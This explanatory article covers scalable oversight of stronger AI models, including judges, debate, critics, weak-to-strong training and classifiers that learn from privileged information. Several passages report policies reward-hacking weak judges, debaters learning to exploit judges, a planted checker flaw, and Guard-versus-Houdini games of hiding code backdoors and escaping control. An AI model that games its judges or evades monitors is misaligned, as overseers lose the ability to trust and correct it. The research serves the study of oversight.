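# Supervising more capable AI models with privileged information

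## What privileged information is, and how it differs from capability

A clerk who could not pass a chemistry exam can still mark one mostly correctly by using the answer key, even if every candidate knows more chemistry. Many methods for training and checking AI systems work the same way. An overseer, meaning a person or model that judges, rewards or corrects another model, is worse at the task than the model it supervises, but makes up for this by knowing something the model does not.

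The term "privileged information" goes back to a 2009 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is any signal available during training but not at test time. This is a little too narrow for oversight, because a monitor that checks a working agent against a bank's own transaction records has an advantage over the agent even though no model is being trained. A wider definition, which covers both training and monitoring, is information that the supervisor has and the supervised model lacks when it acts.

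Models keep becoming more capable than the people and models that supervise them. This difference in ability is the capability gap, and scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger model. Giving the overseer privileged information is one such method.

Some tasks can be checked without an answer key. For example, anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can check a finished puzzle. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes many tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, and adds that preparation can make other tasks easier to check too. Checking an answer to a competition maths problem, for instance, is trivial with the answer key. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* observes that without the key, checking is almost as hard as solving, because the checker needs the derivation.

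### Two separate advantages

Capability is skill at a kind of task, and it carries over from one instance to the next. Privileged information is about the specific instance the overseer is judging, so an answer key for one exam doesn't help with the next. When a large model teaches a small one in training and both see the same question, the teacher's only advantage is capability. If the teacher is instead a copy of the student that has also read the worked solution, its only advantage is information, because the two models have the same weights.

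An overseer can have privileged information, greater capability, both, or neither. A chemistry professor with the answer key has both. A clerk with the key has information without capability, while a clerk without it has neither and must judge an answer by how convincing it sounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied the last case by having copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue before judges chosen for being less capable. Some earlier debate experiments had imitated a capability gap by showing the debaters the right answer, which instead gave the supervised side an information advantage.

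An overseer can be more capable than an agent and still lack the information it needs to check the agent's work. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gives an example in which a weak agent solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands in only some of the squares. A stronger overseer can also solve the puzzle, but most of the solutions it finds will disagree with the submitted squares, so it cannot tell whether those squares belong to a valid solution. The agent knows because it solved the whole puzzle.

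The supervised model may also know things that an overseer, however capable, could not work out from the information available to it. In an example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a coding agent inspects a company's software and finds a hidden fault that its own proposed change would expose. The chief executive who must approve the change cannot read the code, and so lacks both the skill to find the fault and the knowledge that it exists.

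### How a language model learns from reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a set of probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities according to a score. The model being trained is called the policy, or actor, and it assigns probabilities to the next token based on the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For a maths problem, the rollout is the whole answer, and for an agent it also includes its tool calls and their results.

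The score is the reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The model reasons to a final number and puts it in a box, and a short program compares the boxed number with 77. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For code, a program runs the model's work against tests. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward because it comes from checking the result against a known answer or a test. Like the clerk in the opening example, the checking program has the answer, 77, but can't work out which numbers are prime.

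Training repeatedly samples several answers to each of many questions and adjusts the model towards the correct ones. Lambert explains that a positive score makes the tokens in an answer more likely in future, and a negative score makes them less likely. The model learns slowly from raw rewards of 0 and 1, so most methods first subtract an estimate of the reward the model was already likely to get. For example, if the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25.

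This gives every token the same credit, even the bad ones in a successful attempt. A critic, or value function, is a second model that predicts, partway through a rollout, how much reward the rollout will earn. Subtracting the critic's prediction at each token, instead of the group's average reward, lets credit vary from token to token.

### What the overseer knows, and how it reaches the model

The simplest kind of privileged information is ground truth, which can be a reference answer that the overseer takes as correct or a set of tests that the model cannot see. Hindsight is knowledge of what happened after the model acted. In *AHEAD* (2026), a method for training agents in simulated worlds, the environment returns a response after each action, and a response such as "Nothing happens" reveals a mistake that the agent could not have seen when it acted. Hidden context consists of facts about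 the situation that the model cannot see. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) supervises an assistant using a teacher that sees a simulated user's state of mind, which the assistant cannot observe.

Logs, the records of what a system did, fit the definition of privileged information less well. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies them as the primary source on how a system behaves in use, and an overseer without them often has to guess. But an agent usually has its own record of what it did, so logs tend to help the overseer catch up with the agent. They give the overseer an advantage only when they include something the agent cannot see, such as the server's side of a transaction. Overseers can also combine different kinds of information. For example, *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trains an adviser on both the correct answer and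 the traces an agent left behind.

The same fact can reach the model by several routes, which differ in how much information they pass on. A reward passes on very little, because the model receives one number per rollout and never sees the answer key behind it. A teacher, meaning a model whose outputs another model learns to match, passes on far more, because it supplies a full set of probabilities at every token. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that has seen the extra information. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) warns that a teacher that relies on this information may favour reasoning that the student cannot reproduce without it.

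A critic can use the same information more safely, because it changes only the estimate that training subtracts from the reward. This makes learning less noisy without changing the goal of training, provided the information doesn't depend on the token the critic is helping to score. The critic can therefore see a fixed reference answer, but the outcome of the rollout in progress depends on that token, so hindsight about an attempt has to be supplied through a reward or a teacher instead.

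Judges and monitors assess a model's behaviour from outside the model. A judge evaluates an output, and its verdict may become a reward or may just determine whether anyone uses the output. A monitor watches an agent's actions and raises an alarm or blocks them, and the model need not learn from the monitor.

### Splitting an overseer's error in two

Let R be 1 when the model's output is right and 0 when it is wrong. The overseer sees some inputs I and gives an estimate V, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the output is right. The average squared error of that estimate splits exactly into two parts:

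E[(R − V)²] = E[Var(R | I)] + E[(V − E[R | I])²]

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses the inputs perfectly. The second is the distance between the overseer's estimate and the perfect estimate. There is no third part. If m is the perfect estimate, then R − V equals (R − m) + (m − V). Squaring this sum gives a cross term, which averages to zero because m is by definition right on average for any given inputs. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states the result for critics, and it holds for any overseer whose only access to the truth is through I.

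More information can lower the first part of the error and can never raise it, while more capability can lower the second part. Extra information can also raise the second part, because it gives the overseer more to misuse. Venkatraman and colleagues warn that too much extra context may make a real critic worse, and Liang and colleagues' guarantee for the total error assumes a critic flexible enough to ignore what it cannot use.

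A judge's capability is limited by the information it has. Under the data-processing inequality from information theory, nothing computed from an input can contain more information about the truth than the input did. Even a very capable judge cannot deduce what a summary's source said without seeing the source. It may remember relevant facts from elsewhere, but memory is an additional, unreliable input. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a mid-range judge with the source beat the strongest judge without it.

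Taken strictly, though, the inequality would make the answer key worthless. An exam question already determines its answer, so an observer with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, the messages contain the enemy's plans in full, even if the interceptor cannot decrypt them. The paper instead measures how much an input improves the best prediction that a given class of observers can make. By this measure, computation can create information, as decryption does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a related measure on the same principle, that the information in data depends on the observer's computing power.

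The line between information and capability depends on how capable the overseer is. An answer key to a maths problem replaces calculation that the overseer can't do, so it becomes less useful as the overseer improves. But a record of what a customer said on the phone stays useful to even a very capable overseer, because nobody can calculate what the customer said.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions and is right 70% of the time. An overseer who knows only this can do no better than to estimate a 0.7 chance that each answer is right, which gives an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Now suppose the overseer also has an answer key that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the model's.

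The model and the key agree on 68% of questions, either because both are right (0.70 × 0.95) or because both are wrong (0.30 × 0.05). When they agree, the model is right 97.8% of the time, and when they disagree, it is right 10.9% of the time. The remaining uncertainty, averaged over the two cases, is about 0.046. The key therefore removes nearly four fifths of the error that no amount of skill could remove without it.

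Real judges usually give a verdict of "right" or "wrong" rather than a probability. If the key is correct 95% of the time, a judge that always follows it is also correct 95% of the time. A judge that misreads the key one time in ten is correct when it accurately reads a correct key or misreads an incorrect one, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

| Overseer | Verdicts right | Squared error | Left open by the inputs | Due to misuse of the inputs |
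|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key, estimates 0.7 every time | 70% (passing everything) | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Key, weighed perfectly | 95% | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Key, followed as if certain | 95% | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| Key, misread one time in ten | 86% | 0.140 | 0.046 | 0.094 |

The careless judge loses about twice as much accuracy to misreading as to faults in the key. A perfect key would raise its accuracy only to 90%, while careful reading of the existing key would raise it to 95%.

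Both kinds of fault are common in practice. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes wrong annotations from faulty checkers and treats the annotations as the harder problem to fix. Assuming an answer key is 95% correct may be optimistic. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report wrong references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and wrong labels on about 20% of PRM800K, a set of marked steps in mathematical reasoning.

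A model can still learn from imperfect verdicts. In methods that compare each rollout with its group's average, random mistakes multiply the learning signal by a factor J, which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers the judge accepts minus the share of right answers it rejects. J is 0.90 for the judge that follows the key and 0.72 for the one that misreads it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found that the model learns, if slowly, when J is above zero, but wrong answers take over when it is below zero. The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collect on a set of competition maths problems give a J of about 0.90 for a rule-based checker and 0.50 for a language model acting as the checker.

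The assumption of independent mistakes matters more than any of these rates. Suppose a similar model wrote the key, and all of the key's errors fall on questions where the policy makes the same mistake. The judge that follows the key is still right 95% of the time, but it now accepts one wrong answer in six instead of one in twenty, and training reinforces those wrong answers. The problem gets much worse when the policy can produce the error at will. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted a flaw in a checker for arithmetic problems, so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

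## Weak judges with no information advantage

Researchers have tested how well people and language models can judge more capable models without privileged information. Their results give a baseline, because privileged information is only worth having if it helps an overseer do better than these judges did.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how much a strong model can learn from a weak one. Small language models stood in for human supervisors, and large ones for future AI systems that outperform people. For each task, the researchers trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, including the small model's mistakes. The small model had some skill at the task but no privileged information, because it had not seen the correct answers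 to the examples it labelled.

To find out what the weak labels had cost, the researchers also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers. The accuracy of this copy is the ceiling in their measure of success, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

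Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap under a supervisor roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, they usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

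The weak result on reward modelling matters most for oversight, because a supervisor's judgement enters training through the reward model. This model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. With a PGR of 10%, the student in the example above would reach only 63%.

A student can improve on its supervisor because it already has much of the ability from its earlier training, and the supervisor's labels only need to bring it out. But the labels also teach the student the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the peak added about five percentage points to the PGR, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

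On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues got better results by adding a training term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident predictions, even against the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Because the method relies less on the supervisor, it depends on the student's own predictions being good. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, documented in a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, in which strong models behaved well on prompts the weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on those it didn't.

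### Debate when only the debaters have the evidence

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for a weak judge to supervise strong models. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides which is right. The proposal assumes that telling the truth is easier than lying when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as the everyday situation where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

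*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested both methods on reading comprehension. The debaters read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens, and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the arguments and any quotations, which a program checked against the text.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
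|---|---|---|
| The question and two possible answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

Debate clearly helped, but as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, their strong and weak models differed only in access to the story, so the supervised side had the information advantage. The model judge was about 44 points less accurate without the story, and debate recovered about 28 of those points by showing it parts of the story. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The experiment therefore measured how well debate passes on evidence, and we can learn little from it about whether a judge can assess reasoning beyond its own ability.

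*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separated the two kinds of gap by using nine tasks, three of which had an article hidden from the judge. On those three, judges did better with debate than when answering unaided, but no better than when they could read the article. On the other six, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate.

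Both experiments made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose its answer. Judges then found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When a debater chose its side and faced an opponent, judges were much better at spotting wrong choices than with a consultant, and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

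### How success depends on the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to evade it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

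p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent at a particular game therefore wins about one contest in eleven. Each model also had a rating for general ability, from a public ranking of chatbots. A 400-point gap in general ability can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a specific game, so the researchers fitted lines relating the two ratings. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed at a general gap of 400 points. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, each overseeing a slightly stronger model, and assume the chain length that works best.

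| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. That baseline is the only reason Debate looks far safer than the other games. In Mafia and Backdoor Code, the Houdini also knows something the judge doesn't (its own role, or where the fault is), which partly explains the low rates. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they come from fitted lines and from models that were only role-playing an adversary.

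More capable models did better as judges in Debate but no better as debaters, which suggests that oversight might keep up as models improve. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that the better judges may simply have known more of the answers, since the questions stayed equally hard throughout.

### Debate over answers the judge can see

More recent experiments hide no text from the judge, so the main difference between judge and debaters is capability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used debates about scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. The 507 human participants had no expertise in these subjects, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only 7.6 points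 above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy made no significant difference.

GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Human judges' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when they were combined into panels with weighted voting, but no panel method significantly improved the models' accuracy. When copies of the same model discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

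Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identified a condition that may explain when debate works. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge saw the problem, solution and arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The proposer and critic each chose the view they defended.

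The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions, so that a judge could not do well by always giving the same verdict. Compared with consultancy, debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, which training would otherwise reinforce.

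Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking once it had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% under debate. Because both conditions failed together, and in only two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

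In the pairs that did benefit, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. Debate let the judge use the critic's skill. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. The judge therefore depends on the critic and has no independent way to notice mistakes that the critic shares with the proposer. It also has no independent way to notice if the two models cooperate to deceive it, a possibility that Engels and colleagues raise but did not test.

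### Confirmation bias in people who know the model's answer

Overseers often know a model's answer before they start checking it, and may also know that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied people in this position. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered first alone and then after consulting a language model that was right on three of the four questions. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

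Some participants also read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

People had much more time in the second study. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each one and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4. A list of research questions suggested by GPT-4 didn't help. A comparison group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help scored 73%.

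Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and offering some of them a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms three of a model's claims may trust its conclusion even though a fourth claim is wrong.

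An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that some of the success came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. If so, these overseers did have an information advantage, since they knew some facts that the model did not, but that kind of advantage shrinks as models learn more.

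### Weak critics that only suggest revisions

In Jin and colleagues' method, the weak overseer is a small model that suggests improvements to a larger model's answer, which the larger model then revises. The overseer's job is easier because it doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the first answer was right.

The benefit depended on the task. With a critic about a quarter of its size, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A critic that could solve 40% of a set of competition maths problems helped a stronger model improve from 71.7% to 75.0%, which is two more problems out of 60.

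Some of this gain may come from having a second attempt, because the researchers never had the strong model revise its work without a critique. One of their tests suggests this. They allowed 16 attempts at each IFEval task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Phi-4 solved 77.8% of the tasks without revision and 88.0% with it, even though the researchers had chosen, where they could, critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one.

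Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to match a copy of itself that had read the critiques. Its average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On a set of 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The training used only critiques that had led to a correct revised answer. Selecting these critiques required ground truth, so the gains do not show what the weak critic could achieve without privileged information.

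### Training against a judge that lacks the answer

Most of these experiments tested judges on models that were not learning from their verdicts. A model trained on those verdicts can learn what its judge will accept. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school maths problems and used the same model as the judge. The model being trained gave four answers to each problem, and the judge, which saw no reference answer, decided which ones training would reinforce.

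After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%. Zhou compared the answers with the true ones, which neither the policy nor the judge saw, and found that accuracy had stayed at about 20%. The judge's J, the factor by which its mistakes shrink the learning signal, fell from 0.31 to 0.06 because the policy had learned to make mistakes that the judge could hardly tell from correct answers.

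To test whether rewarding the judge's approval caused the reward hacking, Zhou ran a control with the same training method and questions, but rewarded answers for matching the true answer. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. When the judge's verdict was the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. Using the true answers prevented the reward hacking, though the model learned little new maths from them.

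Stronger judges didn't solve the problem. A 14-billion-parameter judge not used in training accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77% after. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used the panel's agreement as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%.

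These results come from a setting that left a lot of room for hacking. Zhou kept the policy's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning first, and a judge can overrate a policy only on the answers it gets wrong. When the policy could reason, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was only 9 points. Hacking also appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model as both policy and judge.

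Debate training may offer some protection. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes two other studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that debate training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on maths, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback.

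Zhou's more direct remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the policy's. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems and was far more capable than the policy, which had to answer without reasoning. On programming problems, the same remedy helped larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. Most of that judge's own solutions were wrong, and a judge that can't solve a problem needs to get the answer from another source.

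## Classifiers trained with a teacher's extra notes

The theory of privileged information starts from an easier situation, in which the learner already has the correct answers and a teacher adds notes. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed it for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier normally learns from pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct category. Vapnik and Vashist used triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is the teacher's note on that example. The finished classifier receives only x, so the notes can affect only how it learns.

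*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting a patient's condition three weeks after surgery. Here x is what doctors know before the operation, and x* can be the hospital's records of past patients' complications during surgery and symptoms a week or two later. In another example, x is a biopsy image, y is whether it shows cancer, and x* is a pathologist's written report on the image. The classifier has to work from the image alone because a surgeon in the middle of an operation has no time to consult a pathologist.

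The teacher in these examples is not a weak overseer. A pathologist is better at diagnosis than a classifier in training, and the surgical records add information from after the fact rather than a teacher's skill. Every example also comes with the correct category, so the classifier doesn't rely on the teacher for the answer.

### Why it helps to know which examples are hard

Vapnik and his colleagues developed the theory for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to separate two categories with a wide margin on either side of the boundary. It gives each input x a score, w·x + b, and the sign of the score is the predicted category. Training aims to make y(w·x + b) at least 1 on every training example, where y is the correct category, written as +1 or −1.

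Real data rarely allow this, so the SVM gives each example some slack, ξ, equal to the amount by which it falls short. If the correct category is +1 and the score is 0.3, the slack is 0.7, and the example is on the right side of the boundary but too close to it. If the score is −0.5, the slack is 1.5. Any slack above 1 means that the classifier gets the example wrong. Training looks for the boundary that solves this problem:

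minimise ‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin, and C is the price of slack.

When a boundary can separate the examples perfectly, the SVM only has to estimate the numbers in w. Otherwise it must also estimate a slack for every example, so it always has more unknowns than examples. Vapnik and Izmailov guessed that these extra unknowns make learning slow. To support the guess, they considered an all-knowing teacher who tells the SVM how much slack each example would have under the best possible boundary. The classifier's error then approaches the best achievable error at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of examples, instead of 1/√n. For example, if a teacher marks a biopsy image as ambiguous, the classifier doesn't have to change its boundary to fit that image.

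Reducing 1/√n to about 0.003 takes 100,000 examples, but reducing 1/n to the same level takes only about 320. This comparison leaves out constants, and the rates describe guaranteed upper limits on the error, so a real classifier may learn faster than either figure suggests.

### SVM+ and its guarantee

No real teacher knows the slacks. The method called SVM+ instead estimates them from the teacher's notes, using a second function, w*·x* + d. Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (2010), write the problem as:

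minimise ½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (w*·xᵢ* + d)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + d) and w*·xᵢ* + d ≥ 0

This is the SVM problem with the free slacks replaced by a function of the notes. After training, the classifier keeps w and b and discards w* and d. The setting γ keeps the slack function simple. Gavrilov (2012) explains in *SVM+* that as γ falls towards zero, the notes lose their influence and SVM+ becomes an ordinary SVM. This flexibility requires tuning four settings instead of two.

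The guarantee for this kind of learning appears in a set of slides by Vapnik, *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it holds with probability 1 − η that:

P(error) ≤ P(ξ(x*) > 1) + O((h + h* − ln η)/n)

The VC dimensions h and h* measure how flexible the boundaries and the slack functions are, respectively. A VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a family of rules can split into two categories in every possible way.

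The term with n in it shrinks at the fast rate. But for learning to be fast overall, P(ξ(x*) > 1), the chance that the slack function marks an example as a mistake, also has to approach its best value quickly. Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that in standard situations it does so only at the slow rate, √(h*/n). Fast learning therefore depends on well-chosen notes, and they offer only a "guess" that a good teacher can supply them.

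Pechyony and Vapnik derived the 1/n rate under two stricter conditions: some function of the notes must match the best classifier's loss on every example, and learning the classifier and the slack function together must itself allow a fast rate. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, disproved Pechyony and Vapnik's claim that the flexibility of this joint problem, measured by VC dimension, is the sum of the flexibilities of its two parts. They constructed two families of rules that each have a VC dimension of 1 but together have a VC dimension of 3.

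The corrected analysis shows that the guarantee cannot beat ordinary learning if h* is more than about 2.25 times h. The notes therefore have to be simple. For example, a sharp copy of a blurred photograph may be too rich to come with any guarantee. The limit applies to worst cases and to one training method, so gains are still possible in practice.

Even when every condition holds, the classifier only approaches the best rule in its family that uses x alone, and more examples without notes would lead it to the same rule. Notes seen only in training can therefore help a classifier use its inputs better, but they can't reduce the uncertainty that remains once those inputs are known. For example, a record of past patients' complications may show which early signs matter, but it can't reveal whether the next patient will have complications.

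### Experiments with proteins, cameras and digits

Vapnik's slides report results on sorting proteins into families. The classifier saw each protein's amino acid sequence, and the notes were its three-dimensional structure, which is slow and difficult to obtain. Of 77 tasks, SVM+ made no improvement on 11 and cut the error rate by a factor of at least 2.5 on 22. On one task, the error rate fell from 43.3% to 6.7%, while on another it stayed at 36.2%. A classifier that could still see the structure at test time made no errors on either task. The notes were unusually good because they almost gave the answer. As Gavrilov points out, human experts define the families by structure.

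Vapnik and Izmailov tried a different method for detecting targets in aerial video from a wide-angle, low-resolution camera. During training, they also had pictures from a high-resolution camera that covered too little ground for routine use. They trained functions to predict 116 features of the sharp pictures from 15 features of the blurred ones, and gave the classifier these predictions as extra inputs. With 192 training examples, this closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between a classifier limited to the blurred pictures and one that used the sharp ones. The predicted features put the information in the blurred pictures into a more useful form, but added no new information about the scene.

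In Vapnik and Vashist's experiment with handwritten digits, an expert wrote poetic descriptions of blurred 5s and 8s, and the researchers turned these into scores for qualities such as stability and aggressiveness. Work from 2014 suggests that such notes may be replaceable. Sharoni and Sabato report that Lapin, Hein and Schiele proved that suitable weights on the training examples can reproduce any solution found by SVM+, the method that learns from the notes. The notes therefore give the classifier little more than one number per example, which sets how much that example counts in training. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' summary of the work, *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, adds that weights learned from plentiful extra data, without any notes, can outperform SVM+ on handwritten digits.

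### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, extended the idea beyond SVMs. They combined it with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger model assigns. Their method trains two models in turn. The teacher learns to predict y from the notes by minimising:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, σ(f_t(xᵢ*))) + Ω(‖f_t‖)

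Here f_t gives the teacher's raw scores and σ turns them into probabilities. The loss ℓ is high when the correct category gets a low probability, and Ω penalises complicated models. The teacher then gives each example a soft label, sᵢ = σ(f_t(xᵢ*)/T), which might be "60% cancer" instead of simply "cancer". Raising the temperature T moves the probabilities closer together. The student sees only x, and minimises:

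(1/n) Σ [(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ)))]

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the student imitates the teacher instead of learning from the correct categories. A soft label, like slack, indicates to the student which examples are hard.

In ordinary distillation, teacher and student see the same input and the teacher is the more flexible model. With privileged information, only the teacher sees the notes, and it can be much simpler than the student because good notes make its task easy. Self-distillation in language models also gives the notes only to the teacher.

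Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 50 input features, 200 training examples and four kinds of notes.

| What the notes contained | Teacher, using the notes | Student alone | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact distance from the true boundary, when some training labels were wrong | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The inputs without their random noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
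| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The teacher was accurate every time, but the student benefited only when the notes revealed a rule that it could apply to x. Clean inputs didn't help, because the noise was random and the test inputs had fresh noise. The two-point gain from clean inputs was not statistically significant. The student also didn't benefit when the relevant features differed between examples, because it was too simple to express the rule.

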